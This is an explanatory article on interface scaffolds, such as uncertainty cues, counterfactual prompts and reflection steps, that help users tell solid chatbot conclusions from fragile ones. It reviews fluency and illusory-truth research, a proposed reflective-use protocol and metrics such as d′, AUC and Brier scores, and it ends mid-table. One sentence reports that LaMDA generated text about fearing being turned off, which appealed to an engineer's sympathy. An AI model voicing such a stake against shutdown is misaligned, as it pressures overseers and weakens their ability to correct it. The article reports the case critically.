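# Interface prompts, cues and counterfactuals that help people tell solid AI conclusions from fragile ones

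## Why solid and fragile conclusions look alike to the reader

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and answers questions by writing one likely word after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people now use their answers to make decisions about health, law, money and work. Some claims in these answers are much stronger than others, but readers can rarely tell from the prose alone which ones would hold up if checked. Designers therefore propose scaffolds, which are interface elements that help users judge an answer for themselves, such as cues, labels, questions or comparisons.

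In an invented case, the manager of an office building uploads the boiler's maintenance log and two winters of gas bills, and asks a chatbot whether to replace the boiler. The chatbot answers: "The boiler had its last service in March 2023. It is losing efficiency. A new one will pay for itself within six years."

The service date is in the log, where the manager could find it in a minute. The loss of efficiency is inferred from gas use, which rose by 18% between the two winters. A worn burner would explain the rise, but so would colder weather or a new tenant who works late. The six years is a guess, because the files don't include the price of a new boiler or the saving it would bring. The model produced the kind of figure such sentences usually contain.

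The three sentences are equally short and matter-of-fact, with no "perhaps" to mark the guess and no page reference to mark the fact. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a general problem, and that a model's recall, inference and unsupported guesswork all look the same to the reader. Chatbots sometimes hedge, but the model generates the word "probably" like any other text, and it may not attach it to the weak claim. The system does contain some information about the difference, since a model's internal probabilities can separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than its readers do.

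### What a claim rests on, and whether it holds

The epistemic status of a claim is what it rests on (a source, an inference, an assumption or a guess) and how firmly. A conclusion is stable if it stays the same when the user rewords the question, regenerates the answer or changes a plausible assumption, and fragile if small, reasonable changes like these overturn it. Regenerating can change the answer because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. The service date stays the same under these changes, but the six years may turn into nine if the manager asks again, and the claim about efficiency loses its support if the manager adds that the second winter was unusually cold.

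Sourced claims are often more stable than guesses, but not always. A model may return the same guess every time because one figure dominates the text it learned from. A sourced claim can be fragile if the log holds two conflicting entries and the answer depends on which one the model uses.

Nor does stability settle whether a claim is true. All four combinations can occur with the same boiler:

| | True | False |
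|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | The log gives March 2023 as the last service, and the engineer did come in March 2023. | The log gives March 2023, but the engineer wrote down the wrong year. Every new answer repeats the error. |
| **Fragile** | The burner really is worn, but the bills alone cannot show it. Mention a cold winter and the conclusion disappears. | "Six years" becomes four or nine when the manager asks again. The real figure is fifteen. |

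Stable falsehoods are hard for designers to handle because rewording the question or regenerating the answer will never expose them. People hold such beliefs too. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, cite a survey in which 48% of teachers in Great Britain and 46% in the Netherlands believed that humans use only ten percent of their brains. Asking those teachers again would presumably have produced the same wrong answer. A stability check finds conclusions that depend on accidents of wording or assumption, but catching a settled error takes outside evidence.

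Some fragile conclusions fit neither column of the table, because the answer depends on a word with several legitimate meanings. A parent asks whether a film is "appropriate" for a child, or an employer asks which applicant is the most "qualified". Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe how a model applies a single reading of such a word and presents the result as fact. In one of their examples, an Iowa school district had to comply in 2023 with a law against library books depicting "sex acts", and used ChatGPT to screen its whole catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. A different reading of the phrase could have produced a different list of books. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that people tend to treat a human adviser's reading as one input to their own thinking, but a model's as the finished answer. The paper is conceptual and does not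 estimate how often this happens. Better facts would not remove this kind of fragility, since a model could describe everything in the film correctly and still apply a different meaning of "appropriate" from the parent's.

### Why easy reading passes for truth

Psychological research suggests that readers often respond to a missing signal with belief rather than doubt, which makes its absence more harmful. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) defines processing fluency as the felt ease with which a person processes something. Repetition, strong visual contrast, rhyme and coherent text all increase it. People seem unable to tell these sources of ease apart, and they tend to take the ease itself as a sign that a statement is true.

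The strongest evidence is that people rate repeated statements as truer. Hassan and Barber showed people 50 plausible but little-known trivia statements, such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days", and asked how interesting each one was. A week later, the 51 participants in the final sample rated the truth of those statements and 50 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. The old statements averaged 4.49 and the new ones 3.76, although all 100 were true. Ratings rose most when people saw a statement a second time, and each further repetition added less.

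People tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The effect is modest and varied considerably between studies. Ye and colleagues also cite experiments in which it persisted when participants were paid to be accurate, and others in which it persisted when they had relevant knowledge of the subject, so expertise may protect readers less than one would hope.

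A chatbot's sentence is usually new to its reader, however, so experiments that make a sentence easier to read without repeating it are more relevant. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", in colours that stood out strongly or only moderately against a white screen. The students judged the moderately visible statements true at chance level and the highly visible ones true significantly more often than chance. But in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies in which contrast had no effect on judged truth, even though people read the high-contrast statements faster. When they combined their data with the published experiments, the effect of colour contrast appeared less robust than psychologists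 had thought.

Rhyme is more closely comparable to polished prose, because it changes a statement's wording but not its meaning. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, asked people how accurately unfamiliar aphorisms described human behaviour. People rated rhyming aphorisms such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" as more accurate than versions with the same meaning but no rhyme ("alcohol unmasks"). None of these experiments used text from a language model, so applying their results on trivia and proverbs to chatbot answers is an inference. An effect in the same direction is plausible, but its size is unknown.

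It can be reasonable to trust a claim more because it is easy to read. Reber and Unkelbach use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to show that this ease, or fluency, is a reliable cue to truth if most of the statements a person has met are true. But fluency helps with a particular claim only if true and false claims also differ in how easily they read. Suppose that 80 of 100 claims are true, and that 90% of the true ones but only 45% of the false ones read easily. Then 72 true claims and 9 false ones read easily, so an easy claim is true with probability 72/81, or about 89%. If a language model writes all 100 claims so that every one reads easily, an easy claim is true with probability 80/100, which the reader already knew before reading any of them. More generally, if P(easy | true) = P(easy | false), then P(true | easy) = P(true). Easy claims still feel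 true, but that feeling no longer helps the reader tell true claims from false ones.

The habit of trusting easy-to-read statements can change, at least in a laboratory. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment, published by Unkelbach in 2007, in which participants first trained on statements they knew to be true or false. For one group, the easy-to-read statements were all false and the hard-to-read ones all true. When that group then saw new statements of uncertain truth, they judged the hard-to-read ones true more often.

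### When the answer matches a hunch

Agreement between a reader and a chatbot can also mislead. If two strangers independently report the same accident, the second report adds evidence to the first. A reader who has a hunch and gets the same answer from a chatbot may feel that the hunch has been confirmed in the same way. But the model learned from human writing, including popular mistakes, so the hunch and the answer may have the same origin. If so, the reader treats the answer as independent evidence when it adds little. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this "false confirmation".

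In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested wrong answers of this kind with puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball's price is 10 cents, and the right answer is 5 cents. In a university laboratory, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, and another 238 could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one at random, with a short rationale in both cases.

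People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. Participants working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles for which it had the right answer and 31.5% of those for which it had the wrong one. Those with access also rated their confidence higher, at 77.0 out of 100 against 65.3 for people working alone, and their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. The pattern persisted in two further experiments, both under time pressure and when people were paid for correct answers and given feedback on each puzzle.

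The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, since some of those participants would have given the tempting answer without it. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the wrong text changed people's answers. The extra confidence could have come from false confirmation or from deference to a machine that seems competent, and the study's design cannot separate the two.

The experiment distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, which Shaw and Nave measured with a three-item questionnaire. Reliance is what a person does with advice, in this case following the chatbot's answer or overriding it. A participant one standard deviation higher in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer, but someone who thinks poorly of chatbots may still copy an answer when tired. Appropriate reliance means adopting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Overreliance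 is adopting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice.

### Why oversight depends on telling them apart

Many safeguards for using AI rely on a person to review the model's output before it takes effect. A doctor signs off a draft note, or an engineer approves generated code before it runs. This adds safety only when the reviewer can pick out the wrong outputs. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are wrong, and the reviewer overrides 20.2% of wrong answers and 7.3% of right ones, the rates Shaw and Nave observed. The reviewer would stop about two wrong outputs, let eight through and reject six or seven good ones. Those rates come from laboratory puzzles and will differ in real work, but the same calculation applies to any reviewer.

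Suspicion alone is a poor remedy. A reviewer who rejected 40 of the 100 outputs at random would, on average, stop four of the wrong ones, twice as many as before, but would also reject 36 good ones. Counting only the errors caught would show an improvement, even though this reviewer cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. A remedy has to improve discrimination, which is how well a person's acceptance or confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure discrimination separately from general willingness to accept.

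Designers have proposed five kinds of scaffold to help users tell solid conclusions from fragile ones. Uncertainty displays attach a word, number or highlight to a claim to show how likely it is to be right. The manager might see "six years" shaded as doubtful, for example. Disagreement displays put several answers, models or arguments side by side, and would show four, six and nine years on the same screen. Labels for what a claim rests on mark it as sourced, inferred, assumed or guessed, and could link the service date to its line in the log. Reflection prompts ask users to think before accepting an answer, for instance by writing down their own estimate of the payback time. Structured counterfactuals show, or ask, what would have to be different for a conclusion to change. For example, a colder second winter would change the conclusion about efficiency.

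## A proposed protocol for reflective use of language models

Rikard, Carl and Victor Rosenbacke and the health-policy researcher Martin McKee have combined several of these scaffolds into one protocol, described in a series of papers that began in October 2025. In the first paper, they claim that epistemic prompts, reasoning cues, conflict framing and structured counterfactuals can slow users down enough to restore their ability to tell solid conclusions from fragile ones. Epistemic prompts are questions to the user about the grounds or limits of a conclusion. Conflict framing means presenting a disagreement openly.

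*Beyond "Hallucinations"* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues for building these into the interface rather than offering a course on bias, which would be cheaper, because knowing about a bias does little to remove it, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman pointed out. The paper also draws on the economist Richard Thaler, whose work on "nudges" showed that a well-designed setting can steer people's choices without restricting them.

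The protocol's diagnostic part, the Rose-Frame, describes how a conversation with a chatbot goes wrong. The Architect's Pen supplies the questions and pauses meant to correct it. Relational Reflective Intelligence is the workflow that combines the two in a software layer between the user and an existing chatbot, so the model does not need retraining.

### Three traps and five signs of drift

"Rose" stands for "Realistic Ontology, Strong Epistemology", or roughly, care about what exists and how anyone knows it. The frame has three traps: mistaking the map for the territory (treating a description as the thing it describes), mistaking intuition for reason (assuming you have thought an answer through because it feels right), and mistaking confirmation for correctness (taking agreement as proof). The third idea predates the series. A staff page at Copenhagen Business School lists a peer-reviewed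 article on false confirmation that Rikard Rosenbacke and three co-authors published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in July 2024.

Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the frame to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious. LaMDA generated text claiming that it was a person, and Lemoine took this as evidence that it was. Its text about a fear of being turned off appealed to sympathy before analysis. When it generated "I like you, and I trust you", he promised to make sure others treated it well, and their words then reinforced each other. In another case, the researchers asked ChatGPT where to find the endangered "Atlas Sheep", an animal they had made up. ChatGPT answered that about 10,000 of them lived in the mountains of Morocco and Algeria.

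The paper's case studies explain its vocabulary well enough, but they cannot show that the frame detects errors, so calling them empirical evidence is too generous. The researchers chose conversations they already knew had gone wrong, then found the traps in them. Nobody checked how often the same traps turn up in conversations that went well, or whether two people using the frame separately would reach the same diagnosis. In the sheep case, nobody was misled, because the people asking knew the animal was fictional.

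Detection matters because the rest of the protocol waits for it. The software would look for five signs of "drift", the series' word for a conversation sliding away from grounded reasoning:

- a fluent answer with little evidence behind it
- an unclear request from the user
- quick agreement on one answer, with no alternatives
- a causal claim with a weak basis in fact
- a pattern mistaken for a real phenomenon

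The series specifies no validated detector for any of these triggers and invites others to develop the measurements. Fluency is little use as a trigger, because nearly all chatbot prose is fluent. Recognising "little evidence" is the same problem as telling solid conclusions from fragile ones. For example, to flag the claim that the boiler is losing efficiency, the software would need to work out that a cold winter could also explain the gas bills.

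A mediocre detector would also do some harm. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are fragile, and the detector flags 80% of the fragile ones and 20% of the stable ones. It would interrupt the user 260 times, 180 of them for stable answers. It would also miss 20 fragile answers, and a user who had grown used to the warnings might assume that those answers were solid.

### The loop and the five-step cycle

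In its simplest form, the Architect's Pen is a loop with three steps. The user first frames the task by stating its purpose, context and any constraints. For example, they might ask for a summary of a contract that covers only the seller's liabilities. The model then generates an answer. Finally, the user reflects on which parts have support, what is missing and what conflicts, and starts again with a more precise request. The name comes from the way architects think by drawing, using sketches to inspect half-formed ideas. The authors say that a complex task may take dozens or even hundreds of passes. At two minutes a pass, a hundred would take more than three hours.

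When the software detects a higher risk, it can add a cycle of five steps. The table paraphrases the authors' example prompts and lists the traps each step is meant to counter.

| Step | Example prompt | Trap |
|---|---|---|
| State | Are you stressed, short of time or hoping for a quick answer? | Intuition for reason |
| Counterfactual | What evidence would prove this reading wrong? | Map for territory; confirmation for correctness |
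| Delay | Wait 15 minutes, or look again tomorrow. Has your judgement changed? | Intuition for reason |
| Transparency | Would you defend this reasoning if a colleague reviewed it? | Intuition for reason; map for territory |
| Outcome | Write down what you expect to happen, and compare it with events in 30 days. | Confirmation for correctness |

In an invented example of the cycle, a solicitor acts for a woman selling her bakery company. The solicitor uploads the contract and asks a chatbot for everything that could make her client pay the buyer after the sale. The chatbot answers that clause 9 limits the seller's liability to £200,000. It offers no alternative reading, and the software starts the cycle.

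The first prompt is about the solicitor's state of mind. Her client wants an answer by five o'clock, so she admits that she is in a hurry and would like the short answer to be true. The counterfactual prompt makes her consider what could defeat the limit. A payment that clause 9 does not cover would, so she searches for "indemnity". She finds a promise, in a schedule at the back, to repay the buyer for any unpaid tax. Clause 9 limits only claims for breach of warranty, so the tax promise has no limit.

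She waits fifteen minutes, rereads both passages and keeps her new view. Many people would skip the wait with the deadline this close. Following the transparency prompt, she then sets out her reasoning as if for a colleague and notices that she has searched for only one word. She reads the remaining schedules herself. For the outcome step, she records a prediction that the buyer will refuse to limit the tax promise and sets a reminder for 30 days. The buyer will probably have replied by then, but a tax claim could arrive years later, so the feedback will cover the negotiation but not the question that matters most to the client.

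Nearly all of the benefit in this example comes from the counterfactual prompt, which works because a solicitor knows what kind of clause could overturn the answer. The owner of the bakery, alone with the same question, might not have known what to search for. The authors accept part of this objection. They expect some novices to lack the skill to reflect and some experts to find the prompts redundant.

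They defend the five steps with earlier psychology, some of it only loosely related to the proposed use. They support the delay by citing Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and a 1989 article on delay of gratification in children. A child's ability to wait for a larger reward is weak evidence about whether an adult judges a chatbot's answer better after fifteen minutes. Other researchers have run trials of reflection prompts and counterfactual questions with AI advice, which give more direct evidence on whether the steps work.

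### Four modes and a stored record

The protocol has four modes because few people would go through the full cycle for a recipe. The Open Pen, for everyday use, adds only a light cue, such as another viewpoint or a highlighted assumption. The Creative Pen rarely interrupts, because someone drafting a story wants more ideas and has little to verify. The Guided Pen, for education, strategy and analysis, adds counterfactual prompts and requests to justify conclusions and state assumptions. The Accountable Pen, for medicine, law, finance and government, requires the full cycle and a stored record.

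Sorting by setting is simple to administer, but the stakes of a question do not always match the setting. A hospital doctor asking for help wording a rota would be in the Accountable Pen, while a man at home asking whether his chest pain can wait until Monday would be in the Open Pen because he is an ordinary consumer. For the protocol to treat him properly, the software would have to judge the stakes of each question as well as its signs of drift.

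The stored record is the Auditable Reasoning Trace, a timestamped file that links the user's framing, the model's output, the reflective steps and the final judgement. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it to a clinical note. They argue that after a chatbot has given harmful medical or legal advice, reviewers often cannot use ordinary logs to distinguish deliberate misuse from user confusion, overreliance or a model that changed its answer when the wording changed. A trace would help with some of this. In the bakery case, a reviewer could see from the trace that the chatbot left out the tax promise and that the solicitor found it.

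They also claim that the trace directly satisfies the EU AI Act's expectations of transparency, traceability and human oversight, but they cite no audit or ruling that accepted one. The trace records what a person typed, which may differ from what the person thought. A solicitor who wrote "checked the schedules" without opening them would leave much the same record as one who had read every page. The software could flag someone who clicks through in two seconds, but it would have more trouble detecting someone who waits a minute while reading email.

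### Six hypotheses and a proposed experiment

The paper presents the protocol as falsifiable and lists six hypotheses. The last column of the table shows whether each metric depends on the user being right.

| Hypothesis | Proposed metric | Does it depend on being right? |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection reduces false confirmation | Share of plausible but false answers that the user accepts | Yes, but it ignores right answers that the user rejects |
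| Repeated rounds of reasoning improve calibration | Correlation between the user's confidence and accuracy | Yes |
| Reasoning through interaction improves learning over time | Retention and consistency of reasoning steps across sessions | No |
| Friction, such as pauses and challenges, makes false claims less persistent | How often an initial false claim recurs uncorrected | Yes, but it ignores true claims that the user abandons |
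| Counterfactual prompts produce more varied hypotheses | Number of distinct lines of reasoning per task | No |
| A reflection score predicts the quality of decisions | The score compared with experts' ratings of the decision | Only through the experts' ratings |

Users could improve the metric for false confirmation just by rejecting more answers at random. The metric for calibration actually measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For example, someone who is 95% confident in every right answer and 90% confident in every wrong one has a perfect correlation between confidence and accuracy, yet is badly overconfident whenever the answer is wrong.

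The proposed experiment would test the hypotheses by having the same people alternate between a standard chat window and the Architect's Pen. They would work on tasks from medicine, law, finance and research whose answers experts can verify. The software would count the turns spent on reasoning, whether the user or the system started them ("reflection depth"), and calculate the share of outputs that users corrected themselves ("correction ratio"). It would also measure how far the meaning shifted between drafts and count the times users produced counter-evidence or revised a conclusion ("falsification events").

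Several of these measures would rise even if the protocol had no effect on judgement. The Architect's Pen adds reasoning turns by design, so it will score higher on a count of turns started by the system. A user who replaces a right answer with a wrong one also adds a falsification event, because any revised conclusion counts as one.

The same problem affects the "Reasoning Quality Index", which would combine reflection depth, correction ratio and expert-verified accuracy. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1 and the index is their average. If people using ordinary chat score 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, their index is 0.33. If the Architect's Pen raises reflection depth to 0.8 and correction ratio to 0.4 while accuracy falls to 0.6, the index rises to 0.60. The protocol would appear to nearly double reasoning quality even though it made people wrong more often. Accuracy should be reported separately as the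 main result, with the other two measures used only to explain it.

The paired design could also understate the effect of the prompts, because someone who has learned to ask what would prove an answer wrong may keep asking it in the ordinary chat window. Giving each person only one interface would avoid this but require more participants. The comparison group would also need as much time as the others, so that any effect of the prompts could be separated from the effect of spending longer on the task.

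The protocol is still a plan, and the papers report no data from users. Their authors say that large-scale testing is still needed. They have invited hospitals, law firms and compliance bodies to run pilots, but no test of the protocol with users appeared to have been published by early October 2026.

### The missing model side

A fifth paper, the technical paper on an "Epistemic Control Loop", is also outstanding. It was still under development in April 2026 and does not appear to have come out since. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose the loop because they argue that even a very reflective user cannot make up for a model whose reasoning becomes unstable without any visible sign. The loop is software that would monitor the model while it generates text. If signs of instability increased, for example because repeated attempts at the same answer disagreed, the software would slow the model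 down or trigger a check. It would also record earlier firm conclusions so that it could catch unexplained reversals.

The case for the loop rests partly on a claim about what models lack, which the opening paper states in two incompatible ways. It first says that a model has "no internal signal" of having moved into fragile reasoning. Later it says that the signals exist but the model has no component to interpret them, and it calls the combined instability signal a promising hypothesis. The second version is easier to defend but still open to dispute. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) concludes what its title says, while noting that models sometimes report the strategies they actually use and at other times seem unable to recognise them. Other researchers have extracted usable signs of uncertainty from models by several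 methods. If such signs are good enough, the protocol becomes more practical, because software could use them to decide when a prompt is worth the interruption.

### The authors' replies to objections

The authors expect users to resist the extra work, but reply that the software would intervene only when it detects drift and that users could choose a lighter mode where the stakes allow. How well this works depends on how accurately the software detects drift, and each needless interruption wastes users' time and tries their patience. The authors also concede that too much structure can make reflection mechanical. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge mixed results for displays of confidence and sources, including cases where poor design made matters worse.

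They worry more about box-ticking. People may type something superficial to get past a prompt, and an organisation under pressure to comply could even automate the reflective steps and file the resulting traces as proof of oversight. They propose random audits, expert review of the traces and checks on actual performance. These could work, but an expert who reviews a trace properly also has to judge the original answer, which is part of the work the chatbot was supposed to save. The traces would also contain sensitive material, so the authors suggest local storage, encryption and limits on access.

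They accept that long reflection could endanger people in emergency medicine, aviation, disaster response and military decisions, so in those fields they would use the protocol only for reviews before and after the event.

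## Measuring whether a scaffold improves judgement

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user accepts or rejects each one. After rejecting an answer, the user works the question out alone and gets it right half the time. The table compares three versions of the interface. The figures are invented, but the first row is fairly close to what Shaw and Nave observed in their puzzle experiment.

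| Interface | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 95% | 85% | 79.5% |
| General warning that AI makes mistakes | 75% | 65% | 73.5% |
| Selective cue on doubtful answers | 92% | 45% | 82.3% |

With plain answers, the user accepts 76 right answers and 17 wrong ones, then works out the other seven alone. On average 3.5 of those seven come out right, which makes 79.5. In general, let p be the share of answers that are right, H and F the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, and r the user's accuracy after rejecting one. Then:

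final accuracy = pH + r × [p(1 − H) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

The warning leaves the user with six fewer right answers. It would still look like a success in a study that measured only overreliance, because it lowers the acceptance of wrong answers from 85% to 65%. With the warning, the user rejects 20 more answers than before, 16 right and 4 wrong, which is the mix they would get by picking 20 at random. The selective cue leads to about ten extra rejections, and eight of those answers are wrong.

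Less overreliance can therefore mean worse decisions. Rejecting an answer helps only if the user's own answer is more likely to be right than the model's, and most of the answers rejected under the warning had a better than 50% chance of being right. The effect of the warning also depends on what users do after rejecting an answer. If they took rejected questions to a colleague who got 90% of them right, the warning would produce 84.3 right answers, compared with 82.3 with plain answers. The totals would be equal if the colleague were right 80% of the time, which is the model's own accuracy.

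### Separating discrimination from caution

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, measures discrimination and caution separately. In the theory, each answer gives the user an impression of how sound it is. Right answers seem sounder on average, but the impressions overlap, and the user accepts any answer that seems sounder than some threshold. Discrimination is measured by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. Caution is measured by the response criterion, c, which is the position of the threshold.

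d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. A d′ of zero means the user cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A negative c means the user is inclined to accept answers, and a positive c means the user is reluctant to accept them.

For plain answers, d′, which measures how well the user tells solid conclusions from fragile ones, is about 0.61, and c, which rises as the user becomes more cautious about accepting conclusions, is −1.34. The warning lowers d′ to 0.29 and raises c to −0.53, while the selective cue raises d′ to 1.53 and c to −0.64. The warning and the cue make the user about equally cautious, but only the cue improves discrimination.

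The gap between the two acceptance rates is ten percentage points with and without the warning, but d′ is half as large with it. The d′ calculation assumes that impressions of right and wrong answers have bell-shaped distributions of equal width. Under that assumption, a user who now accepted 75% of right answers but could discriminate as well as before would accept about 53% of wrong ones instead of 65%. If the assumption is false, d′ can change just because the user's threshold for accepting answers has moved, so researchers should report both acceptance rates alongside d′. They also need enough wrong answers per person, since z is infinite for someone who accepts all of them or none.

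*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied these formulas to ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfake videos. It counted only cases where the person and the AI disagreed. On average, people adopted 34% of the right advice and rejected 80% of the wrong advice. Putting these averages into the formulas gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of +0.63, which suggests that people tended to stick with their own answers and had little ability to tell when the AI was right.

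Whether people look stubborn depends on which cases are counted. The AI in these datasets was right 77% of the time, and people mostly agreed with it to begin with. If agreement counts as acceptance, and assuming nobody abandons an answer the AI shares, the same people accept roughly 82% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones. Their c is then about −0.5, which makes them look credulous. A reader comparing two studies needs to check that both counted the same kind of cases, either all answers or only disagreements.

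The formulas also work with "stable" and "fragile" in place of "right" and "wrong". This substitution would directly test whether a scaffold helps people find fragile conclusions, but stable answers can be false, so a trial also needs to measure accuracy against the truth.

### Measures based on confidence

An accept-or-reject decision hides how sure the user was. Researchers can instead ask how likely each answer is to be right, from 0% to 100%, and measure discrimination by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. (The curve plots H against F for every possible threshold.) The area has a simple meaning. Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random:

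AUC = P(more confidence in the right one) + ½ × P(equal confidence)

An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, a d′ of 0.61 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.67, and a d′ of 1.53 to about 0.86. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that people reading ordinary chatbot explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78.

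AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it gives no information on calibration. For that, researchers commonly use the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the ratings into bins (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), and compare the average confidence in each bin, fₖ, with the share of its answers that were right, oₖ. With nₖ of the N answers in bin k:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |fₖ − oₖ|

The result does not show whether people were too confident or too hesitant, because the formula drops the sign of each difference.

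The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts, combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. If everyone in a bin gives the same rating, and ō is the overall share of right answers, the score splits exactly into three parts:

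Brier = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first part is miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures how well the ratings separate the answers into groups with different success rates. The last depends only on the question set, so no scaffold can change it.

Suppose one reader, Anna, gives each of the 100 answers 80%. Another, Ben, gives 100% to 75 answers, of which 72 are right, and 60% to the other 25, of which only 8 are right.

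| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.104 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.021 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.077 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings are useless for deciding which answers to check. Ben is overconfident, but anyone who checked the 25 answers he rated as doubtful would find 17 of the 20 errors. A warning that lowered everyone's confidence by the same amount could reduce calibration error, and even the Brier score, without making anyone better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

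### Measuring changes of mind

Someone who accepts a right answer may simply have had the same answer in mind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the point that researchers cannot infer reliance from such cases. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed two ratios based on answers recorded before and after the advice, which later experiments such as *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) have adopted:

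- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person changed to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person ended with the right answer.

If the user in the 100-answer example first answers every question alone, with 50% accuracy, about 40 questions count towards RAIR and 10 towards RSR. If the user then switches to the right answer on 30 of the 40 and keeps the right answer on 4 of the 10, RAIR is 0.75 and RSR is 0.40. In a task with two options, when the user's first answer differs from the AI's, RAIR is the rate at which the user accepts right advice, and RSR is one minus the rate at which they accept wrong advice. The two together therefore contain the same information as d′ and c.

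Neither ratio is enough alone, because a person can raise one at the expense of the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. People relied more on the AI, but the result gives little evidence that they had learned when to rely on it. The denominators can also be very small. If an expert is right 90% of the time unaided, only about eight of the AI's 80 right answers would count towards RAIR.

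### Complementary performance

A human and an AI achieve complementary performance if together they do better than either one alone. In the 100-answer example, the AI alone scores 80% and the user with plain answers scores slightly lower, at 79.5%. Only the selective cue produces complementary performance. Real teams often don't achieve it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

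Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictory diagnoses when a team does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. The person would have done better by following the AI every time, which suggests underreliance. But most of the team's errors turn out to be wrong AI answers that the person accepted, so researchers who count errors diagnose overreliance. They also object that the definition relies on hindsight. Accepting an answer that had a 95% chance of being right was a good decision even if the answer turned out to be wrong.

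The alternative starts with two reference points. The baseline is the score from always following either the human or the AI, whichever is more accurate overall. The benchmark is the score an ideal chooser would reach by picking between the human's and the AI's answers case by case. In the example, the baseline is 80% and the benchmark is 90%, the score of someone who rejected all 20 wrong answers and nothing else. The selective cue achieves 23% of that possible 10-point gain.

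They then calculate how well an ideal chooser would do if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the participants did. The gap between the benchmark and this chooser's score is reliance loss, the points lost by following the AI too often or too seldom. The gap between this chooser's score and the participants' score is discrimination loss, the points lost by following the AI in the wrong cases. If the benchmark were 90%, the constrained chooser scored 88% and participants scored 82%, two of the eight lost points would come from how often participants followed the AI and six from poor discrimination.

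Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected overreliance when explanations failed to help. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following its advice on the wrong questions, so persuading them to trust it less overall would have produced almost no improvement. This is the best evidence that a scaffold should help people tell good advice from bad, though the losses from following the AI too often and from following it on the wrong questions will vary with the task.

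### Designing the trial

A trial that can separate these effects needs four groups of participants and one benchmark that requires nobody.

| Condition | What people see | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
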